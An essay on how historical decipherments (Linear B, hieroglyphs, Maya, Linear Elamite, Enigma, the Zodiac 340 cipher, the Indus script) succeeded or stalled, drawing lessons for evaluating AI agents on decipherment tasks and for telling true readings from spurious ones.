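Ventris did not expect the language to be Greek. In a 1940 article he had dismissed the idea as showing "a deliberate disregard for historical plausibility", and his *Work Notes* are full of comparisons with Etruscan. In the autumn of 1951 he noticed that the Greek ending *-eus* was "an almost perfect equivalent" of an ending he had isolated in the tablets. He recorded the match, called Greek a remote possibility and went back to Etruscan. As late as 20 March 1952, he devoted much of Work Note 19 to looking for Etruscan parallels to a single suffix and found none that worked.

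Work Note 20 is dated 1 June 1952. Nash (2024) mentions in *Cracking the Code of Linear B* that this was Whitsunday, so Ventris had a break from the office. He called the note "a frivolous digression" and chose its title, "Are the Knossos and Pylos tablets written in Greek?", only after he had done the work. The note starts from the place names, which would have had much the same form whatever language the scribes spoke.

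The grammar was stronger evidence for Greek than the names were. The adjectives formed from Amnisos read *a-mi-ni-si-jo* and *a-mi-ni-si-ja*, which are the Greek *Amnisios* and *Amnisia* if the script leaves out a final *s*. One possessive ending came out as *-jo-jo*, close to the old Greek ending *-oio*. The nouns in *-eus* changed form roughly as Greek nouns in *-eus* do. Two consecutive words on a chariot tablet read *a-ra-ru-ja a-ni-ja-pi*, "fitted with reins", and the second has an ending familiar from Homer.

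Ventris also wrote down what didn't fit Greek. A sign attached to the ends of words evidently meant "and", but it seemed impossible to equate with the Greek word *te*. He warned that the whole line of thought would probably "come to an impasse, or dissipate itself in absurdities". The sign later became evidence for Greek, because it stood for *qe*, an older form of *te* with a consonant that survives in the Latin word for "and", *-que*.

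Ventris kept transcribing while the note was in the post, and more Greek words appeared. On 18 June he wrote to Bennett that he thought he had deciphered Linear B. Bennett marked corrections in red on the enclosed grid. On 1 July Ventris announced the result on BBC radio.

### The tripod tablet

John Chadwick, a specialist in Greek dialects at Cambridge who had been a wartime codebreaker, heard the broadcast and doubted it. He got a copy of the grid from Myres, spent four days transcribing tablets, and found 23 plausible Greek words, some of which Ventris had not noticed. He wrote to Ventris to offer his help, and Ventris was glad of it. On 28 July Ventris confessed that every other day he became so doubtful of the theory that he would almost rather it were someone else's. Bennett was wavering too, and in October he still expected to believe the theory one day and not the next.

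Ventris and Chadwick finished a joint article, "Evidence for Greek Dialect in the Mycenaean Archives", in November 1952, and it came out the following autumn. Their letters survive in Cambridge, and Thompson (2019), in *The Ventris–Chadwick Correspondence and the Decipherment of Linear B*, uses them to follow the collaboration. By the time the article appeared, a better argument had turned up. Blegen had found more tablets at Pylos in 1952. His team cleaned them over the winter, and in the spring he tried Ventris's values on them himself. In May 1953 he sent Ventris the results for one tablet, an inventory of vessels with a small drawing and a number beside each entry:

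| Drawing | Word beside it | Meaning in Greek |
|---|---|---|
| Cauldron on three legs, with the numeral 2 | *ti-ri-po-de* | Two tripods |
| Pot with four handles | *qe-to-ro-we* | Four-eared |
| Pot with three handles | *ti-ri-jo-we* | Three-eared |
| Pot with no handles | *a-no-we* | Without ears |

"Ear" is the normal Greek word for the handle of a pot. Blegen asked, "Is coincidence excluded?"

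The tablet was, for practical purposes, an independent check on the decipherment. Ventris had fixed the sign values before he saw it, another man applied them, and the drawings showed what the words should mean. Testers would call the tablet held-out text, since it had played no part in producing the reading. Some of it remained obscure. One kind of jar is called *qe-to*, which had no obvious Greek equivalent, and one entry has a form for two objects beside the numeral 1, which Chadwick attributes to a scribal error.

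Bennett accepted the decipherment because of this tablet. Ernst Sittig, a German professor, gave up his rival solution. A. J. Beattie, who had taught Chadwick Greek, never accepted the decipherment and published a long attack on it in 1956. By then Chadwick had found the missing left edge of Evans's tablet of horses and foals in the storerooms of the museum in Crete. The words on it, *i-qo* ("horses") and *o-no* ("asses"), also confirmed the decipherment and showed that Evans had been right about *po-lo*.

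### Scoring the steps

An evaluator could mark much of this work before the final answer existed, or at least mark it by date now that the answer is known. The sources give later checks for seven intermediate results:

| Date | Result | How much was right |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Kober's chart of ten signs | All ten placements |
| About 1950 | Sittig's sound values for 14 signs | 3 |
| 1951 | Ventris's sound values in Work Note 1 | About 30% |
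| November 1951 | Ventris's list of 11 signs with the same vowel | 10 |
| February 1952 | Ventris's sounds for the grid's rows and columns | All 4 vowels, but only 6 of the 15 consonant rows, some approximately |
| 1952 | Myres's values for 32 signs, from Cypriot | 11, some approximately |
| 1953 | Ventris and Chadwick's values for 65 signs | All but one, with minor changes |

The figure for Work Note 1 comes from the writer Margalit Fox, whom Wheeler cites, and most of the others come from Chadwick. Nearly all the claims about which signs belonged together were correct, but most claims about what the signs sounded like were wrong until June 1952, even when the same man made both kinds in the same notes. The grid as a whole had more errors than the two best rows of this table suggest. A test could therefore score the grouping of signs separately from the sounds assigned to them. Kober's chart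 alone contains 25 claims that can be scored: five pairs of signs that share a consonant and twenty pairs that share a vowel.

The table also helps with a disagreement over whether Ventris's mistaken belief that the language was related to Etruscan hindered his analysis. Chadwick maintains that it did not. Palaima objects that Chadwick's account created a "myth of inevitability", and that Ventris was forcing Etruscan-like values on the data until the last few months. Both seem to be right about different parts of the work. The belief spoiled many of Ventris's guesses about sounds but had little effect on the rows and columns, which he derived from spelling and grammar. It probably delayed him, since he had the *-eus* clue more than six months before he followed it up.

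Evans's belief did more harm than Ventris's, because Evans used his to dismiss evidence. Ventris recorded evidence for a theory he thought was wrong, and later spent a holiday testing it. So an evaluator shouldn't penalize an agent just for holding a false theory for a long time. It would be more informative to ask which of the agent's results would still hold if the theory were false, and whether the agent could identify them.

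The work also passed from one person to another. Ventris took the layout of the grid and the argument from inflection from Kober, and the sign list from Bennett, but according to Wheeler he worked out the placements of the signs himself, which protected him from any errors in Kober's. A tester could imitate this by stopping an agent halfway and giving its notes to a fresh one, to see whether the notes are good enough to continue from and whether the second agent checks them. Kober, Bennett, Ventris and Chadwick each did a part that the others had not done, or could not have done as well, and Blegen supplied the check. So a single agent that deciphered a script from the raw inscriptions would have done something that no one person did for Linear B.

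## What kept other decipherments and codebreaking efforts on course, and what stalled them?

Ventris was wrong for years about which language Linear B recorded, and Champollion made the more basic mistake of thinking that Egyptian hieroglyphs didn't record sounds at all. For a long time he shared the view of other scholars of his time, who had read the Greek and Roman authors as saying that each sign stood for an idea.

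### Egyptian: a good theory and a well-prepared scholar

The Rosetta Stone, which French soldiers found in 1799, carries the same decree in Greek, in hieroglyphs and in demotic, a cursive Egyptian script. Thomas Young, an English physician and physicist, matched repeated words in the Greek with repeated groups of Egyptian signs, and published his results in 1819. Polis (2022), in *Le point de vue de Champollion sur son déchiffrement*, finds Young's meanings impressively accurate, but Young proposed few sounds and nearly half of them were wrong. Young was also the first to suspect, correctly, that the script mixed signs for sounds with signs for ideas, which Champollion took years to accept.

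Champollion had a worse theory but was better prepared. He knew Coptic so well that he talked to himself in it, and he had collected inscriptions from all over Egypt. In 1821 and 1822 he matched hieroglyphs and the two cursive scripts sign by sign, showing that they were one system. He concluded that all three recorded ideas rather than sounds. But the Swedish diplomat Johan David Åkerblad had shown in 1802 that demotic, one of the cursive scripts, spelled foreign names by sound. If the scripts were one system, some hieroglyphs had to record sounds too, so Champollion's own result counted against his theory.

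Champollion tested this on two royal names. The Rosetta Stone has the name Ptolemy inside an oval ring. An obelisk from Philae has the same ring and a second one, which a Greek inscription on the base suggested was Cleopatra's. The signs for P, O and L appeared in the right places in both names. The two names gave him twelve signs for eleven letters, and with these he could read Alexander, Berenice and the titles of Roman emperors in other rings. He announced the result in September 1822, in his *Lettre à M. Dacier*.

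Quack (2025), in *Champollions Entzifferung. Ist 1822 das Epochenjahr?*, disputes the usual dating of the decipherment to that letter, arguing that nobody could have used it to read a single Egyptian text. Champollion still thought the script basically represented ideas, and he did not argue that signs for sounds were essential to every inscription until his *Précis* of 1824. According to Quack, even that book was not enough to translate a text accurately, and it contains the kind of guesswork for which people usually criticize Young.

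Champollion found evidence against the theory that each hieroglyph stood for an idea by counting the signs on the Rosetta Stone. He counted 1,419 hieroglyphic signs and 486 Greek words. If the theory were right, the two numbers should be roughly similar, but there are nearly three signs to a word. A small gap could have come from differences between the languages, and even a large one doesn't show which sounds the signs record. According to San José State University, he made the count "rather late" in his work. Copies of the stone had been circulating for about two decades by then, so anyone could have used this simple count to test an assumption that nearly everyone shared.

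Champollion's account of his progress is much less useful to an evaluator than Ventris's *Work Notes*. Polis shows that he rearranged the story to make the *Précis* look like the logical sequel to his early work. He also left out Jean-Jacques Barthélemy, who was the first to suggest that the rings around some groups of hieroglyphs held royal names. Quack doubts the story that the answer came to Champollion on the morning of 14 September 1822. In a letter quoted in *Duelling with Champollion*, Young allowed that Champollion might have borrowed "an English key", but added that the lock was "dreadfully rusty".

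### Maya: one authority, two challenges

Maya scholars held a similar belief more than a century later, and for longer because of the authority of Eric Thompson, an English archaeologist who knew the Maya calendar better than almost anyone. He thought the signs recorded ideas and the inscriptions were about time and the gods, not kings.

In 1952 the Soviet scholar Yuri Knorozov proposed that many Maya signs stood for syllables. He started from a list made in the sixteenth century, when the Spanish friar Diego de Landa asked a Maya informant to write out the Spanish alphabet in Maya signs. Others had dismissed the list because it didn't work as an alphabet. Knorozov realised that the informant had written syllables that sounded like the names of the letters. He then turned to Maya books in which short texts accompany pictures. Above a picture of a turkey he found Landa's sign for *cu* followed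 by an unknown sign. A Maya word for turkey is *cutz*, so the unknown sign should be *tzu*. The same sign begins the word above a picture of a dog, followed by Landa's sign for *l*, and *tzul* is an old word for dog. Knorozov could therefore check each reading against the other and against the pictures.

Thompson attacked Knorozov's work, partly on political grounds. Some of Knorozov's published readings were wrong, which made the attack easier, and most Western specialists continued to side with Thompson for years.

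Tatiana Proskouriakoff challenged Thompson's other belief without working out how any sign was pronounced. The monuments at Piedras Negras in Guatemala stand in groups, and in 1960 she pointed out that the dates in each group span no more than a human lifetime. One sign marks the earliest date in a group, and a different sign marks a date between 12 and 31 years later. She inferred that the first was a ruler's birth and the second the day he took power. Thompson accepted this, although it overturned his view of what the inscriptions were about. She probably persuaded him when Knorozov could not because her argument used the dates, the part of the subject he trusted most, and he could accept it without conceding anything about sounds.

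### Linear Elamite: more text first

The decipherment of Linear Elamite, a script of Bronze Age Iran, stalled after seven sign values because only about 40 inscriptions were known. *Decoding the lost scripts of the ancient world* (Hammer, 2025) describes how the German linguist Ferdinand Bork worked out those values in 1905 by matching the names of a king, Puzur-Sušinak, and a god, Insušinak, on a stone that also carries Akkadian.

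The French archaeologist François Desset decided to look for more inscriptions before trying to read any. Around 2004 he heard of ten inscribed silver vessels and fragments in a private collection. The owners ignored him for years, until a curator they trusted introduced him. He saw the silver in 2015 and photographed 759 signs, about two-fifths of those now known.

In 2017 Desset noticed a recurring group of four signs. He knew the first, *shi*, from Bork's work, and the last two were identical. That pattern fit the name of a king he knew of, Šilhaha, written *shi-l-ha-ha*. Codebreakers can spot ANNA in a row of cipher letters in the same way. He read a second group as Eparti, probably the king's father, and within fifteen minutes he had five new sign values.

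Like Champollion, Desset had to give up an assumption, though in the opposite direction. He expected the script to mix signs for sounds with signs for whole words, and he kept looking for the word signs. He found none and concluded that all 77 distinct signs recorded sounds. He and four colleagues published their sign values in 2022. He says he can sound out 1,810 of the 1,863 known sign occurrences but understands only a few words, because Elamite has no known relatives.

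Scholars still disagree about the result. Antal and Marák's *Proceedings of the 8th International Conference on Historical Cryptology* (2025) introduces Desset, a keynote speaker, as the leader of the decipherment. Jacob Dahl, an Oxford specialist in Mesopotamia, told Hammer that the script probably did have word signs and that much of Desset's work was "complete rubbish".

The silver vessels pose a separate problem because their owners have no documents showing where they came from. A metallurgist found that the alloy matches that of other vessels from the period, but this doesn't date the engraving. Desset argues that no forger could have written so many signs that make sense together, but that argument partly depends on the reading that the vessels are supposed to support. The decipherment couldn't advance without more text, but if the vessels are fake, Desset loses his best evidence.

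### Enigma: the assumption nobody questioned

The Enigma was a German cipher machine. When an operator pressed a key, current ran through three wired wheels, called rotors, to a reflector and back, and lit a lamp beside the cipher letter. The right-hand rotor turned one step at every keystroke, so pressing the same key repeatedly lit different lamps. The military version also had a plugboard that swapped six pairs of letters. A single rotor can be wired in about 4 × 10²⁶ ways.

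Polish codebreakers tried to break Enigma messages in 1928 and gave up. In the autumn of 1932, the Polish Cipher Bureau handed the problem to Marian Rejewski, a 27-year-old mathematician.

Rejewski exploited a German precaution. Operators picked three letters as the setting for each message and typed them twice at the beginning, in case of poor reception. All of them started from the same machine setting that day. The first and fourth cipher letters of every message therefore concealed the same letter. Rejewski (1980), in *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher*, gives three such openings:

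```
dmq vbn
von puy
puc fmq
```

The first message links *d* to *v*, the second links *v* to *p*, and the third links *p* to *f*. With about 80 messages from one day, every letter joins such a chain, and every chain closes into a loop, called a cycle. In Rejewski's example the cycles contain 10, 10, 2, 2, 1 and 1 letters. They come in pairs of equal length because the Enigma swaps letters in pairs, so if pressing *x* lights *y*, pressing *y* lights *x*. Rejewski proved that two letters swapped in this way always belong to different cycles of the same length.

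In the example, *a* and *s* each form a cycle alone, so the machine must swap *a* with *s* at the first keystroke. Many operators lazily chose settings such as *aaa*, which would encipher to something beginning with *s*. Three openings began with *s*, but only *syx scw* also fitted the cycles for the other letters. If that opening stood for *aaa*, many others deciphered to *bbb* or *ccc*, which confirmed the guess. Rejewski could now work out how the machine reshuffled the alphabet at each of the first six keystrokes.

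That gave him six equations with four unknowns: the plugboard, the entry wiring between the plugboard and the rotors, the right-hand rotor, and everything beyond it. In December 1932 French intelligence passed on tables of the German settings for September and October, which it had obtained from a spy. These gave him the plugboard. For the entry wiring, he relied on a commercial Enigma that the bureau had bought, in which the wires followed the order of the keyboard.

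If the equations were correct, certain combinations of the six permutations should have had cycles of the same lengths, but they didn't. In *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma*, Rejewski recalls that he suspected the middle rotor had moved during the six letters, so he tried other days. The middle rotor moves once in 26 keystrokes, so it could spoil about one day in five, and the probability of three bad days in a row would be below 1%. The cycle lengths failed to match every time, and his superiors considered stopping the work.

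Rejewski finally questioned the entry wiring and guessed that the wires ran in alphabetical order. The guess worked on the first test. When British codebreakers met the Poles in July 1939, Dillwyn Knox's first question was how the entry wiring ran. Rejewski believed that not knowing this had stopped the British.

Alphabetical order was easy to guess because few arrangements are as orderly, but the old assumption was harder to doubt because it came from a real Enigma, the commercial model. Rejewski wrote that the purchase of this machine, which should have helped, "greatly impeded the task".

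Marian Rejewski gave the stolen key tables most of the credit for his recovery of Enigma's rotor wiring. He knew a slower way to manage without them, but he doubted that the Polish Cipher Bureau would have had the patience for it. He was also lucky that the tables covered September and October. The Germans changed the order of the rotors every quarter, so the two months had different rotors in the right-hand position, and he could work out the wiring of both. The AI that broke an Enigma message in 2026 could start from wiring that had been public for decades.

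### Zodiac 340: a faint signal and a partial hit

In November 1969 a serial killer who called himself the Zodiac mailed a cipher of 340 symbols to the *San Francisco Chronicle*. A married couple had solved his previous cipher, which replaced each letter with one of several symbols, in about a week. Most people assumed that the new one worked the same way. In *The Solution of the Zodiac Killer's 340-Character Cipher*, Oranchak, Blake and Van Eycke (2024) describe decades of failure, including their own. In 2007 David Oranchak built a web tool that treated the cipher as simple replacement, so its users could not have solved it that way.

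Researchers made test ciphers that fit the assumption and had statistics similar to the real cipher's. Their programs solved the test ciphers easily but failed on the real one, which was evidence against the assumption.

In 2015 Jarl Van Eycke and a forum member called daikon independently found a clue to what else the killer had done, by counting how often pairs of symbols recurred. Pairs of neighbouring symbols had 25 repeats, not far above the average of 20 in random shuffles, but pairs of symbols 19 places apart had 37. The grid is 17 symbols wide, so a symbol 19 places on is one row down and two columns to the right, which suggested that the message may have run diagonally.

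Other oddities led nowhere. Two matching L-shaped patterns appear in only about one in 237,000 random shuffles, but the solvers still know of no link between them and the method. People who look for enough kinds of pattern will find some that are very rare. The period of 19 was a better lead because experiments could strengthen it. Simple rearrangements of the text raised the count from 37 to as many as 45.

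In May 2020 Van Eycke proposed a reading order that was almost right, but his program produced nothing readable from it because the killer had made mistakes while enciphering. Sam Blake, a mathematician in Melbourne, had meanwhile generated billions of reading orders and kept those with many repeated pairs. He and Oranchak ran these through two programs and found nothing. They worried they had missed a hit among so many results, so they decided to run all 655,088 remaining orders again, with finer language statistics and a new version of Van Eycke's software that put spaces between words.

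The second run began on 2 December 2020. By the next day it had produced a text that included HOPE YOU ARE, TRYING TO CATCH ME and THE GAS CHAMBER, though only 23% of the text made sense. Readable fragments were common, but these were unusually similar to the killer's other letters.

Oranchak ran the first nine rows alone through the program instead of trying to improve the gibberish by hand. The result was nonsense, because 153 symbols were too few to determine a key with 63 entries. He then fixed the three phrases in place as cribs. They settled 27 of the 63 symbols and 54% of the text in those rows, which left the program a much smaller search. It soon produced a passage that included THAT WASNT ME ON THE TV SHOW, which was not among the cribs. A man claiming to be the Zodiac had phoned a television programme 17 days before the killer posted the cipher, and had said he didn't want to go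 to the gas chamber.

The same key made the remaining rows partly readable, and the garbled words showed where the killer had broken his own rule by skipping a symbol on one line and writing some words backwards. The three men sent their solution to the FBI on 5 December.

Shared records had helped. Since 2012, Oranchak had kept a public list of factual observations about the ciphers because useful facts were getting lost in forum arguments about suspects. Blake joined after watching one of his talks online. But even an accurate record can mislead. If Van Eycke's reading order had been recorded as "tried, failed", that entry would have ruled out something very close to the answer. A useful record of hypotheses has to describe how each one was tested and why the test could have missed a correct idea.

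### Evidence, assumptions and luck

Some of these efforts were short of evidence, while others had enough and misread it:

| Case | Evidence that arrived late | Assumption that had to go |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | The names on the Philae obelisk | Hieroglyphs record ideas |
| Maya | None that was essential | Signs record ideas, and monuments don't record history |
| Linear Elamite | The silver vessels | Some signs stand for whole words (disputed) |
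| Enigma | The German settings | The entry wiring follows the keyboard |
| Zodiac 340 | None | The symbols are in reading order |

A test with a fixed set of files can examine only how an agent handles assumptions. Desset's most important step was gaining access to ten inscribed pieces of silver. An agent limited to fixed files could at most recognise that it needs more text and say what kind.

Every successful case involved giving up an assumption, but that alone is weak advice because most unfashionable ideas are wrong, as Gordon's Basque reading of the Cretan tablets was. The successful investigators could also quickly find out if they were wrong, by checking their ideas against evidence such as a second royal name or a set of cycle lengths.

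### The failures that left no record

These cases are famous because somebody succeeded, or claims to have, so drawing lessons from them risks survivorship bias. Suppose nine in ten successful decipherers were stubborn. That would tell us nothing about the value of stubbornness if nine in ten of those who failed were stubborn too. Failures are also hard to count. The Poles' failed attack on Enigma in 1928 left only a few densely written sheets of paper. Oranchak and colleagues mention a 2013 study that reported solving the Zodiac's first cipher but didn't give a result for the second, presumably because the method failed.

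We know about some unsuccessful efforts because they are still going on. According to Hammer, the software engineer Sukumar Rajagopal has spent more than 18 years on the Indus script and says he has read 70 of about 4,200 seals, but other researchers read the same signs quite differently. Perono Cacciafoco's team spent three years comparing Linear A with other ancient languages by computer and found no matches. These people have been as persistent as Champollion. The field has begun to make room for negative results, and the 2025 conference on historical cryptology invited papers of up to four pages on them.

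Comparisons within a single case are more reliable than comparisons between successful and failed efforts. When Rejewski changed only one assumption, the calculation worked, so that assumption had clearly been the obstacle. The second Zodiac run is harder to interpret because Oranchak and Blake changed the scoring and the software at the same time.

It is also hard to credit these successes to any one person. Champollion relied on Åkerblad and Young, and Rejewski on a spy and some careless German operators. The Zodiac solvers, who lived on three continents, used ideas and software from a large community of amateurs. When many people try to solve a problem, one may well succeed even if each has little chance. If 300 people each have an independent 1% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The winner's notes will seem to show very good judgement, although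 the others may have worked just as well from a different first guess. Comparing one run of an AI agent with Champollion or Rejewski therefore sets it against the best of many human attempts, most of which were never recorded.

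## How can anyone tell that a decipherment is right?

The computer scientist Rajesh Rao gets emails every week from people who say they have deciphered the Indus script, according to the BBC's *A million-dollar challenge to crack the script of early Indians*. They read the script as different languages, so almost all of them must be wrong, however long they worked. In January 2025 the government of Tamil Nadu, in southern India, offered a million dollars for a decisive decipherment, so someone will have to judge the entries.

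### How much text settles a key

For a cipher, mathematics supplies part of the answer. A wrong key usually turns a ciphertext into gibberish, but if the text is short, some wrong keys will produce sensible words by chance. Douglas Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* calls these "spurious keys". The unicity distance is the length of text at which their expected number falls to about zero. Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, estimated it with a short formula:

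```
U = H(K) / D
```

*H(K)* measures uncertainty about the key, in bits. If all keys are equally likely, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of keys. *D* is the redundancy of the language in bits per letter. A letter picked at random from 26 carries log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. A letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5 bits, because much of the text is predictable, like the *u* after a *q*. The redundancy is the difference, about 3.2 bits per letter.

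A cipher that replaces each letter with another has 26! possible keys, and log₂(26!) is about 88.4 bits. The unicity distance is therefore 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28 letters.

The formula works because only about one in 2^(3.2*N*) strings of *N* letters is sensible English. If wrong keys produce effectively random strings, the expected number of spurious keys is 2^(88.4 − 3.2*N*). Each extra letter divides that number by about nine, and it drops below one at the 28th letter. This estimate matches experience, since 20-letter ciphertexts usually have several solutions and 30-letter ones nearly always have only one.

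The redundancy depends on how much the codebreaker knows about the language. According to the lecture notes *Information Theory* (2005), a program that uses only the frequencies of single letters in English would need about 164 letters to single out a key. One that also uses the frequencies of letter pairs would need 59, and one that uses all the long-range patterns of English would need 25.

The three notes about Anna contain 37 letters, nine more than the unicity distance, yet BURN THE MAP and RUIN THE MAP both fit. The unicity distance is an average for ordinary text, so exceeding it doesn't guarantee that the value of a sign that occurs only once can be determined. A decipherment can be right as a whole and still have unsupported values for its rare signs.

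### Freedom in the method

The figure of 28 letters applies only if the codebreaker uses one fixed table of replacements. Any further choice makes it easier to find a solution by chance. In general, the text must contain enough evidence to rule out the false solutions that the method allows.

Choices that the decipherer makes once are cheap. The Zodiac solvers had to choose a letter for each of 63 symbols, which amounts to 63 × 4.7, or 296 bits, and calls for about 93 letters of text. They also tried an enormous number of reading orders. But even a billion reading orders add only 30 bits, since one order has to serve for the whole message, and nine more letters make up for them. The cipher has 340 symbols, so its solution is safe. (The unicity distance assumes unlimited computing time. A real program often needs much more text, which is why 153 symbols were not enough for the solvers' software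 until they added cribs.)

Choices that the decipherer makes again at every sign are much more expensive. Suppose each cipher letter may stand for either of two letters, and the codebreaker picks whichever suits the word. That adds one bit of freedom per letter, which cancels one bit of redundancy. If *f* is the freedom per letter, the formula becomes

```
U = H(K) / (D − f)
```

With *f* = 1, the unicity distance rises from 28 letters to 40. With ten alternatives for each letter, *f* is 3.3 bits, which is more than the redundancy of English, so no amount of text could rule out a false reading.

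People who decipher scripts often allow themselves this sort of freedom. They supply missing vowels, skip awkward signs, divide words wherever it suits their reading, or treat two different signs as variants of one. Sinha and Ashraf (2025) complain of Indus decipherments that go to absurd lengths to reduce hundreds of signs to combinations of a few dozen. Many of these read the signs as a language that was present in the region only after the Indus civilisation had ended.

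Shannon's formula also requires a known language, because otherwise nobody can tell which readings are sensible. For lost scripts, the archaeologist and linguist Elizabeth Barber's 1974 book *Archaeological Decipherment* gives a mathematical procedure for estimating how much text a provable decipherment needs, depending on the type of script. She writes in Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A* (2023) that with less text than that, nobody can prove or disprove a proposed decipherment. This explains the many readings of the Phaistos Disk, including one as a "double hymn to Zeus and the Minotaur".

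Barber thinks Linear A has barely enough text for a decipherment even if its language belongs to a known family, and too little if the language is unrelated to any known one or works like the Semitic languages. In those languages, the consonants of a word carry its basic meaning and the vowels carry much of its grammar. Arabic *kataba* means "he wrote" and *kutiba* means "it was written". In a syllabary these would be *ka-ta-ba* and *ku-ti-ba*, which share only the last sign, so an investigator looking for Kober's kind of pattern could easily miss that they are forms of one verb.

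### Tests that have persuaded scholars

A sign in Babylonian cuneiform could have several sounds and could also stand for a whole word, so sceptics suspected that scholars chose whichever reading suited them. In 1857 William Henry Fox Talbot translated a long inscription of the Assyrian king Tiglath-Pileser I and sent the result under seal to the Royal Asiatic Society in London. The Society obtained separate translations of the same text from Henry Rawlinson, Edward Hincks and Jules Oppert. Its examiners opened all four and found that they agreed on the general meaning and often on the details, with Rawlinson's and Hincks's agreeing most closely.

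If the system had allowed readers to invent meanings, four people working separately would have produced different stories. But they had learned from one another's publications, so the test could not rule out errors they shared. Agreement between four runs of the same AI model would be weaker evidence, because the runs share the same training and may well make the same wrong guess.

A decipherment can be tested on text that the decipherer didn't use to work it out, such as the tripod tablet from Pylos. If the text was still in the ground when the decipherer published, the test doesn't depend on anyone's honesty.

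External facts can confirm a reading too. On several Linear A tablets, the number after the word *ku-ro* is the sum of the numbers above it, so *ku-ro* must mean something like "total" in whatever language the scribes used. Occasionally someone has kept the answer and can check a proposed solution against it, as with the enciphered sculpture Kryptos.

A *control corpus* is a set of scrambled, invented or meaningless texts in which a sound method should find no reading. It directly measures how much freedom a method gives the decipherer to choose a reading, which is useful because few decipherers can count their own choices in bits. If the method produces equally fluent readings from nonsense and from the real inscriptions, its readings of the inscriptions are no evidence that the decipherment is right.

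### Can statistics show that signs record a language?

A decipherment of the Indus script can be right only if the signs record a language, and scholars disagree about whether they do. Steve Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel argued in 2004 that they don't, noting that the texts average fewer than five signs, rarely repeat long phrases and contain many signs that occur only once. The Indologist Asko Parpola countered in *Is the Indus Script Indeed Not a Writing System?* (2008) that five signs are enough for a short noun phrase in a script that mixes signs for words with signs for syllables.

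Rao and colleagues answered in 2009 by measuring conditional entropy, which is how uncertain the next sign is given the current one. It is low for a rigid sequence and high for a random one. The Indus signs fell between the two, near natural languages. *Statistical analysis of the Indus script using n-grams* (2009) likewise modelled how each sign depends on the one before it. Sproat objected that a random process that picks each sign independently of the one before can have the same intermediate entropy if some signs are much more common than others.

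Raghavendra (2026), in *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment*, tested this objection by building a system of signs known to record no language. The result, SIGIL, is a computer-generated set of 3,000 short texts from an imaginary bureaucracy. A seal might name a patron god, a guild, a rank and an allowance of goods, and end with a validating emblem. Every text has a meaning, but no sign stands for a sound or a word.

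On most of the usual measures, SIGIL looks much like the Indus script. Its conditional entropy is 3.6, between English letters at 2.4 and English words at 3.9, while random signs score 5.9. A published classifier that had labelled Pictish symbols as writing labelled SIGIL "writing: syllables", and did so for all 27 variants that Raghavendra tried. When Raghavendra deleted one sign from a text, a statistical model's shortlist contained the missing sign 85% of the time, compared with 74% for a similar model in the published Indus experiment.

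Raghavendra's main result is weaker than it sounds. Of 54 methods in the literature, six met the paper's conditions for exact scoring, and SIGIL got the same result as the Indus script on all six. But none of these results is evidence for language. Two of the methods detect the direction of writing, three test whether a formula for word frequencies fits (it fits neither corpus), and the last puts both corpora in its non-linguistic category. The entropy and classifier results bear more directly on the dispute, although to get them Raghavendra had to fill in details that the original publications left out.

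SIGIL was also built with the published statistics in mind. That is fair, since one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that only language produces such statistics, but it doesn't show how often real emblem systems produce them.

*How Non-Linguistic Is the Indus Sign System?* (Nair, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It compares 1,916 Indus inscriptions with two invented systems, one like heraldry and one like administrative codes, and with seven real ones, including totem poles, Pictish stones and heraldic descriptions. None of the nine matched the Indus script on all the measures, which Nair drew from Farmer and colleagues' objections. For example, 33% of Indus signs occur only once, compared with 10% in the invented heraldry and 44% in the invented codes. Nair also found 43 different five-sign phrases that recur in separate inscriptions, which partly answers the objection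 about repetition.

Some of these differences come from the generators, though. Nair set the invented heraldry to match the average length of the Indus texts, 4.4 signs, but it averaged 4.0, and the scorecard counts this miss as a difference between the Indus script and heraldry. Nair also didn't run any known language through the scorecard, so the Indus script may differ from writing as much as it differs from these nine systems. The statistics show that the Indus signs follow rules, but they don't show what the rules are for.

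### Reading the Indus script in Sanskrit, Tamil and Japanese

In *A cryptanalytic decipherment of the Indus script*, the pseudonymous researcher yajnadevam (2024) treats the inscriptions as one large cryptogram of the kind Shannon described and reads them as Sanskrit. The method matches patterns of repeated signs with dictionary words, and yajnadevam uses the unicity distance to argue that there is enough text to determine a unique reading.

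Sebastian Nehrdich (2025), in *Most recent iteration of the same claim*, spent an evening checking the result with a Sanskrit parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. The parser failed less than 10% of the time on genuine Vedic texts, but it failed on the supposed Indus Sanskrit about as often as on German, and more often than on Latin. Nehrdich admits that this was not a thorough study, but the design was good because it included real Sanskrit to show that the parser worked and other languages to show what failure looked like.

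Raghavendra tried a reconstruction of yajnadevam's method on SIGIL. A program gave each sign a letter and searched for the key that let it divide the most texts completely into dictionary words:

| Language of the "reading" | Texts read, with the key fitted to all of them | Held-out texts read, with a key fitted to the others | Texts read with random keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.0% | 74.2% | 6.5% |
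| Sanskrit | 88.1% | 61.0% | 5.8% |
| Tamil | 67.7% | 44.1% | 9.5% |
| Sanskrit, with looser spelling and grammar | 97.1% | 93.2% | 27.9% |

All of these readings are false, because SIGIL contains no language. Shannon's formula would not have exposed the error. Assigning one of 26 letters to each of SIGIL's 419 signs is a choice of about 1,970 bits. At 3.2 bits per letter, about 615 letters of English should be enough to settle that choice, and the corpus has 13,717 signs. But the formula assumes that there is a message and that a correct reading must look like ordinary English. Dividing a string of four or five letters into dictionary words is far easier than producing a sentence, so each letter constrained the readings by much less than 3.2 bits.

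Raghavendra fitted six separate keys for the looser Sanskrit, each to a different resampling of the texts. Each key could read more than 93.5% of the corpus, but they agreed on only 9.3% of the sign values. This resembles the 1857 comparison with programs in place of scholars, except that the programs produced different readings.

On 24 November 2026 the data scientist Siva Raj announced on X that Claude had helped to decipher the Indus script as an early form of Tamil. According to National Geographic's *Can AI Crack the Code to the Indus Script?* (2026), Claude first replied that the task was impossible without a Rosetta Stone, but they continued after Raj asked how people had deciphered Linear B. Raj's preprint assumes that most signs stand for whole words and that many seals contain names and titles, arranged as an opener, a middle, a count and a closer. Claude judged what each sign depicted,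 such as a fish, and translated it into Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, a family of languages in eastern and central India. It then assessed which language's names fitted the seals best.

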